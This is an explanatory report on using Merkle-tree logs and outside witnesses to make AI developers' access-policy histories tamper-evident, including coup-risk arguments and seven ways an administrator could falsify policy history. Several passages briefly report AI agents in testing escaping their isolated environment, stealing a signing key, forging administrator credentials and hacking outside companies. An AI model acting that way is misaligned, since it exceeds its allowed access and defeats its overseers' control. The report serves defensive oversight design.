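# Tamper-Evident, Externally Witnessed Histories of Access Rules at AI Developers

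## Access rules at an AI developer and how their history can be falsified

An AI developer's access policy is the set of machine-readable rules that determine who may use each of its systems and models, and how. One rule might let a research team send questions to an unreleased model. Another might let a few engineers copy the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, which anyone with enough computers could use to run the model. These rules change often, and the people who administer them can usually also change the record of past rules.

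One remedy is a tamper-evident history, in which the developer enters every version of its access policy in a log built on a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes that makes later edits detectable. Outside parties called witnesses keep signed summaries of the log. This follows the model of Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that lets outsiders spot wrongly issued website certificates. No AI developer appears to run such a log for its access rules yet. Whether one would reveal a retroactive or hidden rule change, to whom, and how soon depends on how the rules work and what a dishonest administrator could do to their history.

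### From request to decision

The policy decision point is the component that reads the access policy and permits or denies each access request. For example, when an engineer tries to download a file of model weights, the storage system holds the request and sends the policy decision point the engineer's identity, the action, the file, and perhaps the machine and the time. The policy decision point looks for matching rules, and the storage system releases the file only if the decision is permit. Most such systems deny a request if no rule matches.

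A policy version is the complete state of the access policy between one change and the next, so altering a single line creates a new version. If P(t) is the version in force at time t and r is a request, the policy decision point computes D(P(t), r), which is either permit or deny. An engineer who makes the same request on Monday and Tuesday can therefore get different answers if the policy changed in between.

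Under the usual procedure, someone proposes a rule change, a colleague reviews it, and an automated job loads the approved text into the policy decision point. The server's administrators, whoever maintains the loading job, or an intruder with an administrator's stolen password can bypass this procedure and overwrite the loaded text directly. A senior executive without technical access can do the same through an administrator willing to follow orders. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, senior leaders have authority over safeguards in general. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards that a highly capable model needs before deployment, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

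Outsiders see little of AI developers' access rules. OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) mentions strict access controls around training environments and valuable algorithmic secrets. The company tightened its controls in the summer of 2026, after models in an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes stricter limits on permissions and network access across the research systems, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) announces further controls on access to model weights. Readers of such announcements learn that the rules changed, but not what they previously permitted.

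Access rules matter more for models in internal use, because these often run without the safeguards that protect the public versions. If a model will help with nearly anything, the rule on who may use it is one of the few barriers left. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI complained about the missing safeguards at a briefing in Washington in September 2026, as Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'*. OpenAI has acknowledged that it deliberately left safeguards off during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic has said that its Claude models were running without the usual safety monitoring when they hacked three companies during testing.

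### Why anyone would falsify old rules

After a suspected leak, investigators want to know whether each past access was legitimate at the time. They take the record of a request r made at time t, look up P(t), the version of the rules in force at that time, and work out D(P(t), r) for themselves. They can't use today's rules, because an employee who copied a model in March may have been allowed to do so then but not by June.

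Anyone who controls the history of the access rules can determine whether a past request appears to have been permitted, without altering the record of requests. Adding a permission to an old version of the rules makes a forbidden download look permitted. Removing a permission can hide a suspect, because investigators who use the March rules to list everyone who could have copied a stolen model that month will leave out anyone whose permission was removed.

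The gravest reason to care about this is the risk of an AI-enabled coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe this risk in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. A coup has always needed the cooperation of many people, but they argue that AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy could remove that need. They identify three sources of danger: AI workers openly loyal to one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access by a few people to the strongest models.

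The argument about exclusive access is that rival groups could hold one another in check if everyone had these capabilities, but access will probably narrow. Rising costs, faster progress at the frontier and government centralisation could leave only one or a few leading projects. Inside a project, managers will restrict the most dangerous models, but the restrictions may not bind the chief executive, who could demand unmonitored use, citing productivity or legal liability. Heads of state could make similar demands, citing national security. Once AI systems do the research, human researchers will no longer need access to the best models, as they do now. Leaders with exclusive access might also conceal how capable their models have become.

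An access policy would record much of this narrowing line by line as it happened, if the people who benefited from it could not edit those lines later.

Forethought's first recommendation is to set rules requiring AI systems to obey the law, refuse to help anyone get round the developer's security, and refuse to build hidden loyalties into other systems. Developers can write such rules into model specs (documents that describe how an AI system should behave) and into contracts with governments. Forethought observes that internal company policies are easy to adopt and remove, while laws are hard to pass and repeal. Access rules are internal policies, so they too are easy to adopt and remove.

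They judge that the most significant security threat comes from insiders, above all senior executives. They suggest that staff use models without guardrails only through interfaces that log and monitor use, or only with the permission of several people. They also recommend that different teams control different stages of development and that more than one person review all code. Finally, they propose taking a digital fingerprint of a model's weights right after training, saving it in several safe places and regularly checking that the weights still match it. This resembles a witnessed log. The fingerprint is useful because no single person can reach all the copies, and a fingerprint of the access policy would be useful for the same reason.

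On transparency, they want developers to disclose who uses AI systems, for what and with how much computing power. Where full publication would be dangerous, the details should still go to many employees, government officials, legislators from all major parties and expert bodies, and the public should get a redacted version. Independent auditors would need enough access to check that the information is accurate and the redactions are fair.

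A leader powerful enough to stage a coup could first switch the safeguards off. The paper raises this objection and gives two answers. The first is that some safeguards, such as contract terms and government oversight, cannot be removed without another party's consent. The second is that many would-be usurpers may be opportunists who would act only if an easy opportunity arose. The second answer relies on a guess about character. The first is stronger, and it applies directly to a history of access rules, since a company cannot take back a record that outsiders already hold.

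The risk that an ordinary employee could steal model weights is reason enough to want that record, even for someone who thinks a coup is unlikely. Guarding against a coup sets a higher standard, because the record must then hold up against the people who run the company, and internal audit is not designed for that.

### Two cases of circumvented controls

The best-documented unauthorised change to instructions at an AI developer was made to the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. A system prompt is the standing text that a developer gives a chatbot before any user's message. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone altered the prompt of the Grok account that answers users on the social network X. According to the xAI statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, the change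 directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated the company's policies. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa.

xAI had a review process for prompt changes, and whoever made this one got round it, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recounts. The company did not disclose who that was, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025). It promised extra checks so that employees could not alter the prompt without review, and a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. It also undertook to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, together with a changelog.

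This was the second such episode in three months. In February 2025, Grok had briefly followed an instruction to ignore sources that mentioned Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an engineering lead at xAI, blamed a rogue employee and said the company reversed the change as soon as users began pointing it out, according to *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*.

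Publishing the prompts was an improvement. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI had not clarified whether Grok's remarks questioning the death toll of the Holocaust had anything to do with the May change. With a dependable history of prompts, outsiders could have checked which instructions were in force when Grok made those remarks. But a file on GitHub shows only what the company chose to put there, and it doesn't prove that the chatbot runs on the same text.

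In the other case, which involved no employee, AI agents used a series of exploits in July 2026 to gain full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, according to OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident.

Neither case concerned employee access rules. The Grok changes affected what a chatbot was told to say, and the OpenAI agents broke into research computers through security flaws. Both are evidence that people, and now AI agents, can get past the controls on important systems at leading developers, but they don't show how often anyone tampers with permissions. Users could also see Grok's odd answers and complain, whereas they would not see an administrator quietly gain the right to copy model weights.

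### Hashes, signatures and the trouble with ordinary logs

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length string called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 256 bits (32 bytes). The same file always gives the same hash, but moving one comma in the file gives an unrelated one. Some files must share a hash because there are more possible files than hashes, but nobody knows a practical way to find two that do. Finding any such pair by trial and error would take around 2^128 attempts, and matching the hash of a particular file would take around 2^256. Someone who keeps a document's hash can therefore check years later whether a copy matches the original.

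A digital signature shows that the holder of a private key signed a particular message. The signer computes the signature from the message and the private key, which stays secret. Anyone can then use the signer's public key, which can be shared freely, to check that the signature fits exactly that message. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature on a new message. A signature does not prove when the signer made it, or that the signer didn't also sign a contradictory message. Once someone else has taken the private key, a valid signature is also little evidence of who signed. OpenAI reports that during the July 2026 incident, agents obtained the signing key of Artifactory, a package manager on the company's internal systems, and used it to forge administrator credentials.

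Ordinary audit logs use neither tool, or use them in a way that leaves the administrator in control. In the basic kind, a program adds a line to a file for each change, recording the time, the account, and the old and new values. This works well against employees who cannot write to the file. But an administrator with full control of the server can edit lines, briefly stop the program, turn back the clock or restore an old backup. The administrator can also turn off any setting that forbids edits.

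Some logs add a chain of hashes, in which each line includes the hash of the line before it. Changing an old line breaks the chain unless the administrator also recomputes every hash after it, which takes a computer seconds even for millions of lines. If each line is also signed and the signing key is on the same server, the administrator can sign the new lines too. Copying the log to a second machine helps only to the extent that someone else controls that machine.

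Git, the software most programmers use to keep the history of their code, has the same weakness. It identifies each saved change, or commit, by a hash that covers the files, the previous commit's identifier, the author, the dates and a description. Editing an old commit therefore changes the identifier of every later one, and a colleague who still has the old identifiers will notice. But whoever controls the server can replace the whole history with a rewritten one. An auditor who downloads it for the first time can't detect this from the hashes, because they are all consistent with each other.

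The dates are even less reliable, because Git accepts whatever date the author's computer supplies. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude chatbots on a web page. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, had an AI coding tool turn that page into a Git history "with fake git commit dates", so that readers could browse the changes in order. Willison disclosed that the dates were fake, but Git would also have accepted them from someone who meant to deceive.

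### Seven ways to falsify a policy history

This section uses the example of a fictional developer that has had seven policy versions, v0 to v6, all in one spring. The same administrator manages both the policy server and the record of past versions.

| Version | In force from | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| v0 | 2 March | First complete policy; only the weights team may copy model weights |
| v1 | 9 March | Outside testers may query the newest model |
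| v2 | 14 March | The administrator may also copy model weights |
| v3 | 17 March | The administrator's permission to copy weights ends |
| v4 | 30 March | A second research team may query the newest model |
| v5 | 13 April | The outside testers' access ends |
| v6 | 4 May | Copying weights requires the approval of two people |

In June the weights are found outside the company, and investigators ask who could have copied them in March. The administrator wants to hide having had access under v2. Someone in that position could falsify the history in seven ways, some of which require planning ahead.

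1. Rewriting a past version. The administrator removes the line about weights from the stored text of v2 and leaves the rest alone, so the history still has seven versions.
2. Deleting a past version. v2 disappears, the later versions move up a number, and v1 seems to have lasted until 17 March.
3. Backdating a version. Suppose the administrator had copied the weights on 12 March, two days too early. Changing the start of v2 to 11 March would make the forbidden download look permitted.
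4. Showing different histories to different people. Colleagues who remember v2 see the true record, while the investigators receive one without it.
5. Never logging a change. In March the administrator alters the live rules on the policy decision point directly, and the history never contains v2 at all.
6. Making a brief change and reversing it. The permission lasts two hours in the middle of the night instead of three days. A history that stores the policy once a day misses it completely.
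7. Logging a change under a misleading description. The full text of v2 goes into the history with the note "routine clean-up of storage permissions", and a busy reviewer moves on.

An auditor outside the administrator's control could expose several of these plans. If the auditor had kept a hash of the whole history since 20 March, then rewriting, deleting or redating v2 in June would produce a mismatch. Two auditors who compared hashes would discover if they had received different histories. Neither check would detect an unlogged change or a two-hour permission that falls between daily copies. Even if the record of v2 is complete and genuine, somebody still has to read it and ask why an administrator needed the weights.

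## How a Merkle-tree log exposes edits to past policy versions

An auditor needs the full text of every version covered by a saved hash of the whole history to check that hash, and the hash no longer matches once the developer adds another version. The auditor therefore also needs a way to verify that the history behind a newer hash extends the history behind the old one. Hash chains and Merkle trees both provide this but differ in how much data the auditor has to fetch.

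### Hash chains

Applied to policy versions, the chain of hashes that some audit logs use has this formula:

C(i) = H(C(i−1) || v(i))

Here H is the hash function and || joins two strings end to end. The last value, C(6), therefore depends on all seven versions. An auditor who noted C(3) on 20 March can ask for v4, v5 and v6, compute three hashes and compare the result with the developer's current value. If the administrator has rewritten v2 in the meantime, the two values differ.

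The work of proving that a version belongs to a hash chain grows in proportion to the chain's length. Showing that v2 belongs to a chain ending at v6 also requires v3, v4, v5 and v6, because each one is used to compute the next hash. In a chain of 10,000 versions, a proof about an early one contains nearly 10,000 items. If the chain links 32-byte hashes of the versions rather than their full text, the proof is about 320 kilobytes, a trivial download today, but chains become impractical for logs with many millions of entries.

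### Building a tree over seven versions

A Merkle tree combines the hashes in pairs. The usual recipe comes from Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, a specification that engineers know as RFC 6962. It has one formula for an entry d and another for a node that joins two hashes:

- leaf hash = SHA-256(0x00 || d)
- node hash = SHA-256(0x01 || left || right)

The prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes with the values zero and one. To arrange n entries, the log puts the first k on the left and the rest on the right, where k is the largest power of two smaller than n, and then divides each side in the same way. Seven versions split into four and three, and the three split into two and one. With L for the hash of a single version and N for the hash over a range of versions, the whole calculation looks like this:

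```
L0 = SHA-256(0x00 || v0), and likewise L1 to L6

N(0-1) = SHA-256(0x01 || L0 || L1)
N(2-3) = SHA-256(0x01 || L2 || L3)
N(4-5) = SHA-256(0x01 || L4 || L5)

N(0-3) = SHA-256(0x01 || N(0-1) || N(2-3))
N(4-6) = SHA-256(0x01 || N(4-5) || L6)

R7     = SHA-256(0x01 || N(0-3) || N(4-6))
```

R7 is the root. The calculation takes 13 hashes, seven for the leaves and six for the nodes. Moving a comma in v2 changes L2, N(2-3), N(0-3) and R7, and leaves the other nine unchanged. The log's operator signs the root together with the size of the tree. This signed statement is the checkpoint, which RFC 6962 calls a "signed tree head".

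The prefixes stop anyone from passing off a node as an entry. Without them, the 64 bytes made by joining N(0-1) and N(2-3) would hash to N(0-3) whether they were a pair of nodes or the text of a policy version. A log with just two entries, that string and the string made from N(4-5) and L6, would then have the root R7. Checking the signed size would expose this particular trick, because the signed size is seven, but the prefixes prevent every confusion between nodes and entries and add only one byte to each hash's input. Cryptographers call this property second-preimage resistance. Given one list of entries, nobody can find a different list with the same root.

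### Proving that v2 is in the log

Suppose an investigator has the checkpoint for size seven and receives a file that is supposed to be v2. The inclusion proof consists of three hashes: L3, N(0-1) and N(4-6). The investigator works upwards from the file:

1. Hash the file with the prefix 0x00, which gives L2.
2. Join L2 and L3 and hash them with the prefix 0x01, which gives N(2-3).
3. Join N(0-1) and N(2-3) and hash them, which gives N(0-3).
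4. Join N(0-3) and N(4-6) and hash them, which gives R7.

If the result equals the root in the checkpoint, the file is identical to the third entry in the log. The entry's position and the size of the tree determine the order in which to join each pair, so the proof needs only the hashes, 96 bytes in all. The investigator receives none of the text of the other six versions. The proof establishes what the log contains, but it is not evidence that the policy decision point ever used that text.

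### Linking an old checkpoint to a new one

The auditor's checkpoint from 20 March has size four, because v3 was then the latest version. Its root, R4, covers v0 to v3, which form the left subtree of the later tree. R4 therefore equals N(0-3), and the consistency proof from size four to size seven is a single hash, N(4-6). The auditor computes SHA-256(0x01 || R4 || N(4-6)) and checks that the result is R7.

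Other starting points require more hashes. An auditor with a checkpoint from 15 March, when the log held three versions, needs L2, L3, N(0-1) and N(4-6). N(0-1) and L2 rebuild the old root, which proves that they match the history recorded in the checkpoint. Combining the same two hashes with L3 and N(4-6) rebuilds the new root.

Now the administrator deletes the line about weights from v2 and recomputes the tree. L2, N(2-3), N(0-3) and R7 all take new values, marked here with a prime:

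R7′ = SHA-256(0x01 || N(0-3)′ || N(4-6))

The administrator signs a fresh checkpoint containing R7′, and the auditor asks for a consistency proof from size four. A valid proof would be a hash x for which SHA-256(0x01 || R4 || x) equals R7′. But R4 is the original N(0-3), and R7′ was computed from N(0-3)′, which is different. The administrator would therefore need two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, which are infeasible to find.

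The administrator could instead choose any x, compute a root from R4 and x, and sign that root. The consistency check would pass, but the root would still have the true v2 beneath it, so no inclusion proof could connect the altered text to it. Each approach therefore fails one of the two checks.

Deleting v2 is also detectable, since v3 would move into its place and change the hashes above. So is changing v2's effective date, if the entry includes that date. A date that was already false when the entry was added is harder to catch, but old checkpoints limit how far the developer can backdate the entry undetected. If an auditor received a checkpoint of size two on 12 March, and the third entry gives 11 March as its effective date, the developer either recorded the rule late or invented the date.

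A checkpoint protects only the versions already in the log when it was taken, and only once an outsider holds it. The administrator could have rewritten v2 undetected between 14 March, when it entered the log, and 20 March, when the auditor took the checkpoint. Hourly checkpoints would shorten that six-day gap to at most an hour. After that, the auditor would detect an edit the next time they requested a consistency proof, so more frequent requests would reveal edits sooner.

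### What the proofs cost

Each level of the tree adds one hash to an inclusion proof, and doubling the number of entries adds one level. A log of 10,000 versions has 14 levels below the root, because 10,000 falls between 2^13 (8,192) and 2^14 (16,384). An inclusion proof therefore needs at most 14 hashes, or 448 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. A consistency proof can need one more hash, for a total of 480 bytes. A developer that changed its rules ten times a day would take almost three years to reach 10,000 versions.

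A chain needs only 320 kilobytes at this scale, so the saving from a tree is just a convenience. A stronger reason to choose a tree is that public logs of website certificates have tested its format and software under far heavier use.

### Where the design came from

Ralph Merkle introduced these trees in his 1979 doctoral thesis as part of a digital signature scheme, according to *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (Cox, 2019). In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach adapted them to a log that keeps growing and named the resulting structure a history tree. Their main advance was a short proof that an older log is the beginning of a newer one. RFC 6962 uses essentially the same structure but differs in how it handles trees that are not full.

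Crosby and Wallach assumed that a logging server might be dishonest from the first day, and they counted insiders with high-level access among the threats. This threat model fits an administrator who manages both the access rules and their history. Much earlier work assumed instead that the server was honest until an intruder took it over, and tried to protect the records from before the break-in.

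To measure performance, they collected four million log messages from 13 of their department's servers and replayed them 20 times, for a total of 80 million. A proof that a randomly chosen message was in the log took about 3 kilobytes. The same proof from a hash chain would have taken 800 megabytes, since an average of 40 million hashes would lie between the message and the end of the chain. On one processor core, their program added 1,750 messages a second. Signing took 83% of that time, and they calculated that moving the signatures to other machines would raise the rate to 10,500. The program produced 8,600 inclusion proofs a second for recent messages, but only 32 a second when it had to fetch old data from disk.

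These figures come from a desktop computer of the time running SHA-1, a hash function that produces 20-byte outputs and that researchers broke in 2017. SHA-256 makes the proofs somewhat longer. Neither the older hardware nor the longer proofs matter much for a policy log, which would receive a few entries a day.

Crosby and Wallach warned that if the operator knows nobody will ever compare a certain checkpoint with a later one, the operator can safely alter the entries under it, and the log is no longer tamper-evident. They concluded that every checkpoint must have some chance of being audited. They suggested that auditors could check a random sample, because an operator who tampers regularly will almost certainly get caught. Sampling is a poor fit for access rules, where one edit may be all the administrator needs. If auditors check one checkpoint in ten, someone whose edit requires disowning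 a single checkpoint escapes detection nine times out of ten. Because the proofs are under 500 bytes, auditors can check every checkpoint instead.

The same work describes a method that could help investigators search a policy log. The program attaches a flag to certain entries, marks every node that has a flagged entry beneath it, and includes the marks in the hashes. An auditor can then request all the flagged entries and verify that none is missing, without downloading the rest. For instance, an investigator could request every version that changed the permissions on model weights. The method depends on someone setting the flags correctly when the entry is added. An administrator who described v2 as "routine clean-up of storage permissions" would be unlikely to flag it as a change to the weights rule.

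### Certificate Transparency

The largest use of such logs is on the web. When a browser opens a secure connection, the website presents a certificate in which a certificate authority vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to that site. Browsers trust many authorities, and in general any of them can vouch for any site. If an authority makes a mistake or is hacked, it can issue a certificate that lets a stranger pose as a bank, and before Certificate Transparency logs existed, the bank might never have found out.

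Laurie, Langley and Kasper, all then at Google, designed a system to let site owners see false certificates for their sites, rather than to prevent those certificates. A certificate authority sends each new certificate to one or more public logs, usually just before issuing it. The log immediately returns a signed promise to add the certificate to its Merkle tree within a fixed period, the maximum merge delay, which is conventionally 24 hours. The website sends this promise to the browser with the certificate, and the browser refuses any certificate without a valid promise. Monitors download every new log entry and look for certificates that site owners never requested.

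Laurie and colleagues had the log sign a promise to add each certificate to the tree within a set time, the merge delay, so that authorities could issue certificates without waiting for the tree to be updated. A false certificate can therefore work for up to a full merge delay before any monitor can see it. If the log misses the deadline, anyone holding the promise can ask for an inclusion proof, and the log's failure to produce one is evidence that it broke the promise.

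Most of the parts have a counterpart in a log of access rules:

| Certificate Transparency | A policy log at an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Certificate authorities issue certificates | Administrators issue policy versions |
| Log operators add certificates to a Merkle tree | The developer adds policy versions to a Merkle tree |
| Browsers refuse certificates without a promise from a log | The policy decision point would refuse versions outside the log |
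| Monitors look for certificates that nobody requested | Monitors would look for rule changes without a good reason |

The comparison is weakest in the second row. A certificate authority can send its certificates to logs that other organisations run, but the developer in this design both writes the rules and operates the log. A 24-hour merge delay would also be too long for access rules, because a permission that lasted two hours would become visible only after it had ended.

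Browsers made the system compulsory in stages. Chrome first required it for Extended Validation certificates, a premium kind, on 1 January 2015, according to Google's *Certificate Transparency*. Chrome now requires it for every publicly trusted certificate. A certificate usually carries promises from two logs, or three if it is valid for more than 180 days, and at least two of the logs must have different operators. DigiCert, a large certificate authority, stopped letting customers keep their public certificates out of the logs on 1 June 2026, according to its *Logging all public trust TLS/SSL certificates to CT logs*.

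Google also audits the logs that its browser relies on. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes a program that checks whether the logs are available, include the certificates they should and keep their trees consistent. Some checks run in near real time. Engineers take turns handling the alerts and aim to respond within 24 hours. A policy log would need similar monitoring, but checking the hashes is a separate job from reading the entries, which site owners have sometimes neglected to do.

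### Tiled logs and direct proofs

The original logs became expensive as the web grew. Aas (2025) writes in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* that Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, came to issue more certificates in a day than existed in all of 2013. Its logs kept their data in large databases, at a cost of nearly a million dollars a year. Readers sometimes overloaded the logs by trying to download everything. Several important logs across the web also exceeded their maximum merge delay, which can lead browsers to stop trusting a log.

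Tiled logs, which the engineer Filippo Valsorda proposed for certificates in 2023, store the same tree in fixed files, or tiles, of 256 hashes each. A reader who wants a proof downloads the relevant tiles and picks out the hashes, so the server does no calculation and ordinary web caches can hold the files. The reader downloads more data than before; Cox estimates that a proof in a log of 100 million entries takes about 24 kilobytes of tiles.

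A typical tiled log also adds a certificate to the tree before it responds, which removes the merge delay but makes the response slightly slower. The response includes the certificate's position in the log, so a reader can find the proof without a separate lookup.

Chrome began accepting tiled logs in March 2025, provided their merge delay was a minute or less (DeBlasio, 2025, *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*). At first, every certificate still needed a promise from one log of the older kind, but Chrome has since dropped that requirement. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* lists only tiled logs as operating. Other operators, including Google, still have older logs.

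*Static Certificate Transparency*, published by the certificate search service MerkleMap, explains why the service will not support tiled logs and disputes Let's Encrypt's cost figures. It estimates that storing 20 terabytes costs $27,600 a year, and puts the whole database at no more than $200,000. These estimates use list prices, whereas Aas was describing actual bills, which also covered large machines for serving readers.

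The argument over cost hardly applies to a policy log. The leaf hashes of 10,000 versions would fit into 40 tiles, about 320 kilobytes, so any outside party could keep a complete copy. Transparency.dev's *Introducing TesseraCT* reports that Google's program for tiled logs handled 1,700 submissions a second in a cloud test, far more than a policy log would need. With so few entries, the log can add each policy version at once and return an inclusion proof instead of a promise to add it later.

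The web is moving toward the same design. In the planned Merkle Tree Certificates, an authority signs one root that covers many certificates, and each website sends the browser a short proof that its certificate is under that root. According to Google, quoted in SecurityWeek, nobody can issue such a certificate without including it in a public tree. The immediate motive is to reduce the amount of signature data, because signatures that can withstand quantum computers are much longer than today's and this design lets one signature serve many sites. Google and Cloudflare, a company that carries much of the web's traffic, have been testing the system. Zorz (2026), in *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027*, reports that Cloudflare plans to issue these certificates from early 2027. Ristić (2026), in *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates*, expects them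 in production by roughly the end of that year.

### When the operator rebuilds the tree

All these proofs start from a checkpoint that the verifier already trusts. As with a signed hash chain, an administrator who runs the log can alter v2, recompute the hashes above it and sign new checkpoints with the log's key. If the administrator can also replace every saved copy of the old checkpoints, the false history passes every test. An investigator who first sees the log in June then can't detect the edit from the log, just as someone who downloads a rewritten Git history can't detect the rewrite from that download.

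But a single old checkpoint held by an outsider is enough to expose the edit. The checkpoint carries the log's signature, so the developer cannot plausibly deny issuing it without claiming that someone stole the signing key.

An operator who cannot destroy that checkpoint can instead keep extending the true history for the auditor while giving investigators the false one. Both would receive valid proofs. Cox notes that the operator would have to maintain both histories from then on, and that the two sides would discover the deception if they compared histories even once. Under the 2013 specification, users of a log were expected to exchange checkpoints, but the method was left for a later document. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021) still had no method to include in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, and conceded that users must treat each log as a trusted third party.

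## How outside witnesses stop a log from showing different histories

An operator can do the most harm with two versions of a log by showing one to the policy decision point and the other to the monitors, who would then approve rules that no system applies. Witnesses prevent this "split view" by refusing to sign a checkpoint that conflicts with one they signed earlier.

### Two valid trees for one log

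On 14 March the fictional developer's log holds v0 and v1, and its latest checkpoint has size two and root R2. The administrator wants permission to copy the model weights but doesn't want the monitors to know. Suppose the policy decision point loads a version only if it arrives with a signed checkpoint and an inclusion proof. The administrator can't leave the change out of the log, so they write two different third entries. The real one, v2, grants the permission, and the decoy, v2*, differs from v1 only by one spelling correction.

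```
L2  = SHA-256(0x00 || v2)
L2* = SHA-256(0x00 || v2*)

R3  = SHA-256(0x01 || R2 || L2)     for the policy decision point
R3* = SHA-256(0x01 || R2 || L2*)    for the monitors
```

The administrator signs both roots. The policy decision point receives v2 with R2 as its inclusion proof, and the monitors receive v2* with the same proof. Both files pass the check. A monitor who kept the checkpoint of size two can also confirm that R3* extends it, using L2* as the consistency proof. The policy decision point can do the same for R3 with L2.

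Over the following weeks the administrator adds v3 to v6 to both trees. These later entries can be identical, but the roots will never match again, because one tree contains L2 and the other L2*. Comparing checkpoints of equal size from the two trees would expose the deception. However, the administrator controls the servers that run the policy decision point and can stop it from contacting any monitor.

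### How a witness handles a checkpoint

C2SP, a project in which engineers maintain shared cryptographic specifications, sets out the exchange between a log and a witness in *tlog witness*. It works roughly as follows:

1. The log sends the witness a new checkpoint, the size of the last checkpoint that this witness signed, and a consistency proof from the old size to the new one.
2. The witness checks the log's signature and looks up its own record of the last checkpoint it signed for this log. If the log gave the wrong old size, the witness refuses and replies with the right one, so that an honest log can try again.
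3. The witness uses the proof to check that the new root extends the old root.
4. If it does, the witness replaces its record with the new checkpoint and returns a cosignature, which is a signature over the checkpoint and the current time. If it doesn't, the witness refuses.

The witness has to save the new record before it releases the cosignature. Otherwise, a crash or two simultaneous requests could lead it to sign both trees.

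In the example, every witness starts with size two and root R2 on record. The administrator sends R3 to one of them with L2 as the proof. The witness computes SHA-256(0x01 || R2 || L2), gets R3, and cosigns. If the administrator then sends the same witness R3*, the witness refuses, because its record already has size three and two trees of equal size are consistent only if their roots are equal. If the administrator claims that the old size is two, the witness replies "3", the size on its record. The administrator also can't get a cosignature by waiting for v3 and sending a decoy tree of size four, because that would require a proof that this tree extends R3, and none exists.

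The attempt also leaves evidence. C2SP's *tlog checkpoint* forbids a log from signing a checkpoint inconsistent with one it signed before. A witness that has received both R3 and R3* has two roots for size three, both signed by the developer, and anyone can see that they conflict. The protocol requires a witness to keep only the latest checkpoint it accepted, so a witness for a policy log should also keep the ones it refuses.

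For each log, a witness stores one size and one 32-byte root. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* explains that this small burden makes it possible to run witnesses free of charge as a public service. A witness never needs the entries, so its operator can see how many policy versions exist and when the log added them, but not what they permit. This means a witness cannot judge a rule, and would cosign the decoy as readily as the real v2. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* gives the example of a log of firmware, the software built into devices, where a witness could not verify that the firmware was genuine.

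Niels Möller, a developer of Sigsum, a project that makes free software for logging digital signatures, argued on the project's mailing list in 2022 that two cosignatures from the same witness prove that the log's larger tree still contains everything in the smaller one. A single cosignature might be the first that the witness ever made, so it establishes only what the witness has on record. That is enough for a policy decision point about to load v2, which needs evidence that outsiders have recorded a root covering v2 and will notice if the administrator later tries to remove it.

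### How many witnesses must agree

A single witness might be offline, or its operator might help the administrator. A verifier, such as a policy decision point or a monitor, therefore has a list of n witnesses and accepts a checkpoint only if at least k of them have cosigned it. The number k is the quorum.

Suppose two conflicting checkpoints both reach the quorum. At least k witnesses signed one and at least k signed the other. Let b be the number of witnesses that signed both. Adding the two groups counts those b witnesses twice, so the groups together contain at least 2k − b different witnesses. The list has only n, which gives:

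2k − b ≤ n, and therefore b ≥ 2k − n

An honest witness signs only checkpoints that extend one another, so all b witnesses must be colluding with the administrator. A split view thus needs at least 2k − n colluders. The quorum also limits how many witnesses can be missing on an ordinary day, because the log needs k cosignatures and can do without n − k. With seven witnesses, the choices look like this:

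| Quorum out of 7 | Colluders needed for a split view | Colluders the log withstands | Absentees the log withstands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 7 | 6 | 0 |

A quorum of three would not prevent a split view, because the administrator could show each tree to a separate group of three honest witnesses. A quorum of five is the balanced choice because two colluders can't produce a split view, and the log can still add versions while two witnesses are offline. If two witnesses are offline and two hostile ones also refuse to sign, only three cosignatures remain. Rule changes then have to wait, but the delay doesn't let a false history through.

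A witness that loses its records counts as a colluder too, even if its operator is honest. After a reset it has no record of signing R3, so it would accept R3* as the first checkpoint it had received.

The formula can also be used to test existing setups. Valsorda built a small server for looking up people's public encryption keys, backed by a log, to demonstrate how little code this takes. Its users require cosignatures from two of three witnesses, which belong to Google, the VPN company Mullvad and Geomys, Valsorda's own software maintenance organisation. Since 2 × 2 − 3 = 1, one colluding witness is enough for the log to show different histories. Geomys also runs the log, so in principle it could show one tree to Google's witness and another to Mullvad's, then cosign both. This hardly matters for a demonstration, but in a policy log the developer's own witness should not count towards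 the quorum.

### Why both sides need overlapping witnesses

The calculation assumes that the policy decision point and the monitors use the same list of witnesses. In the extreme case Möller describes, they trust entirely separate witnesses, and the log can show each set a different tree without anyone noticing, even if every witness is honest.

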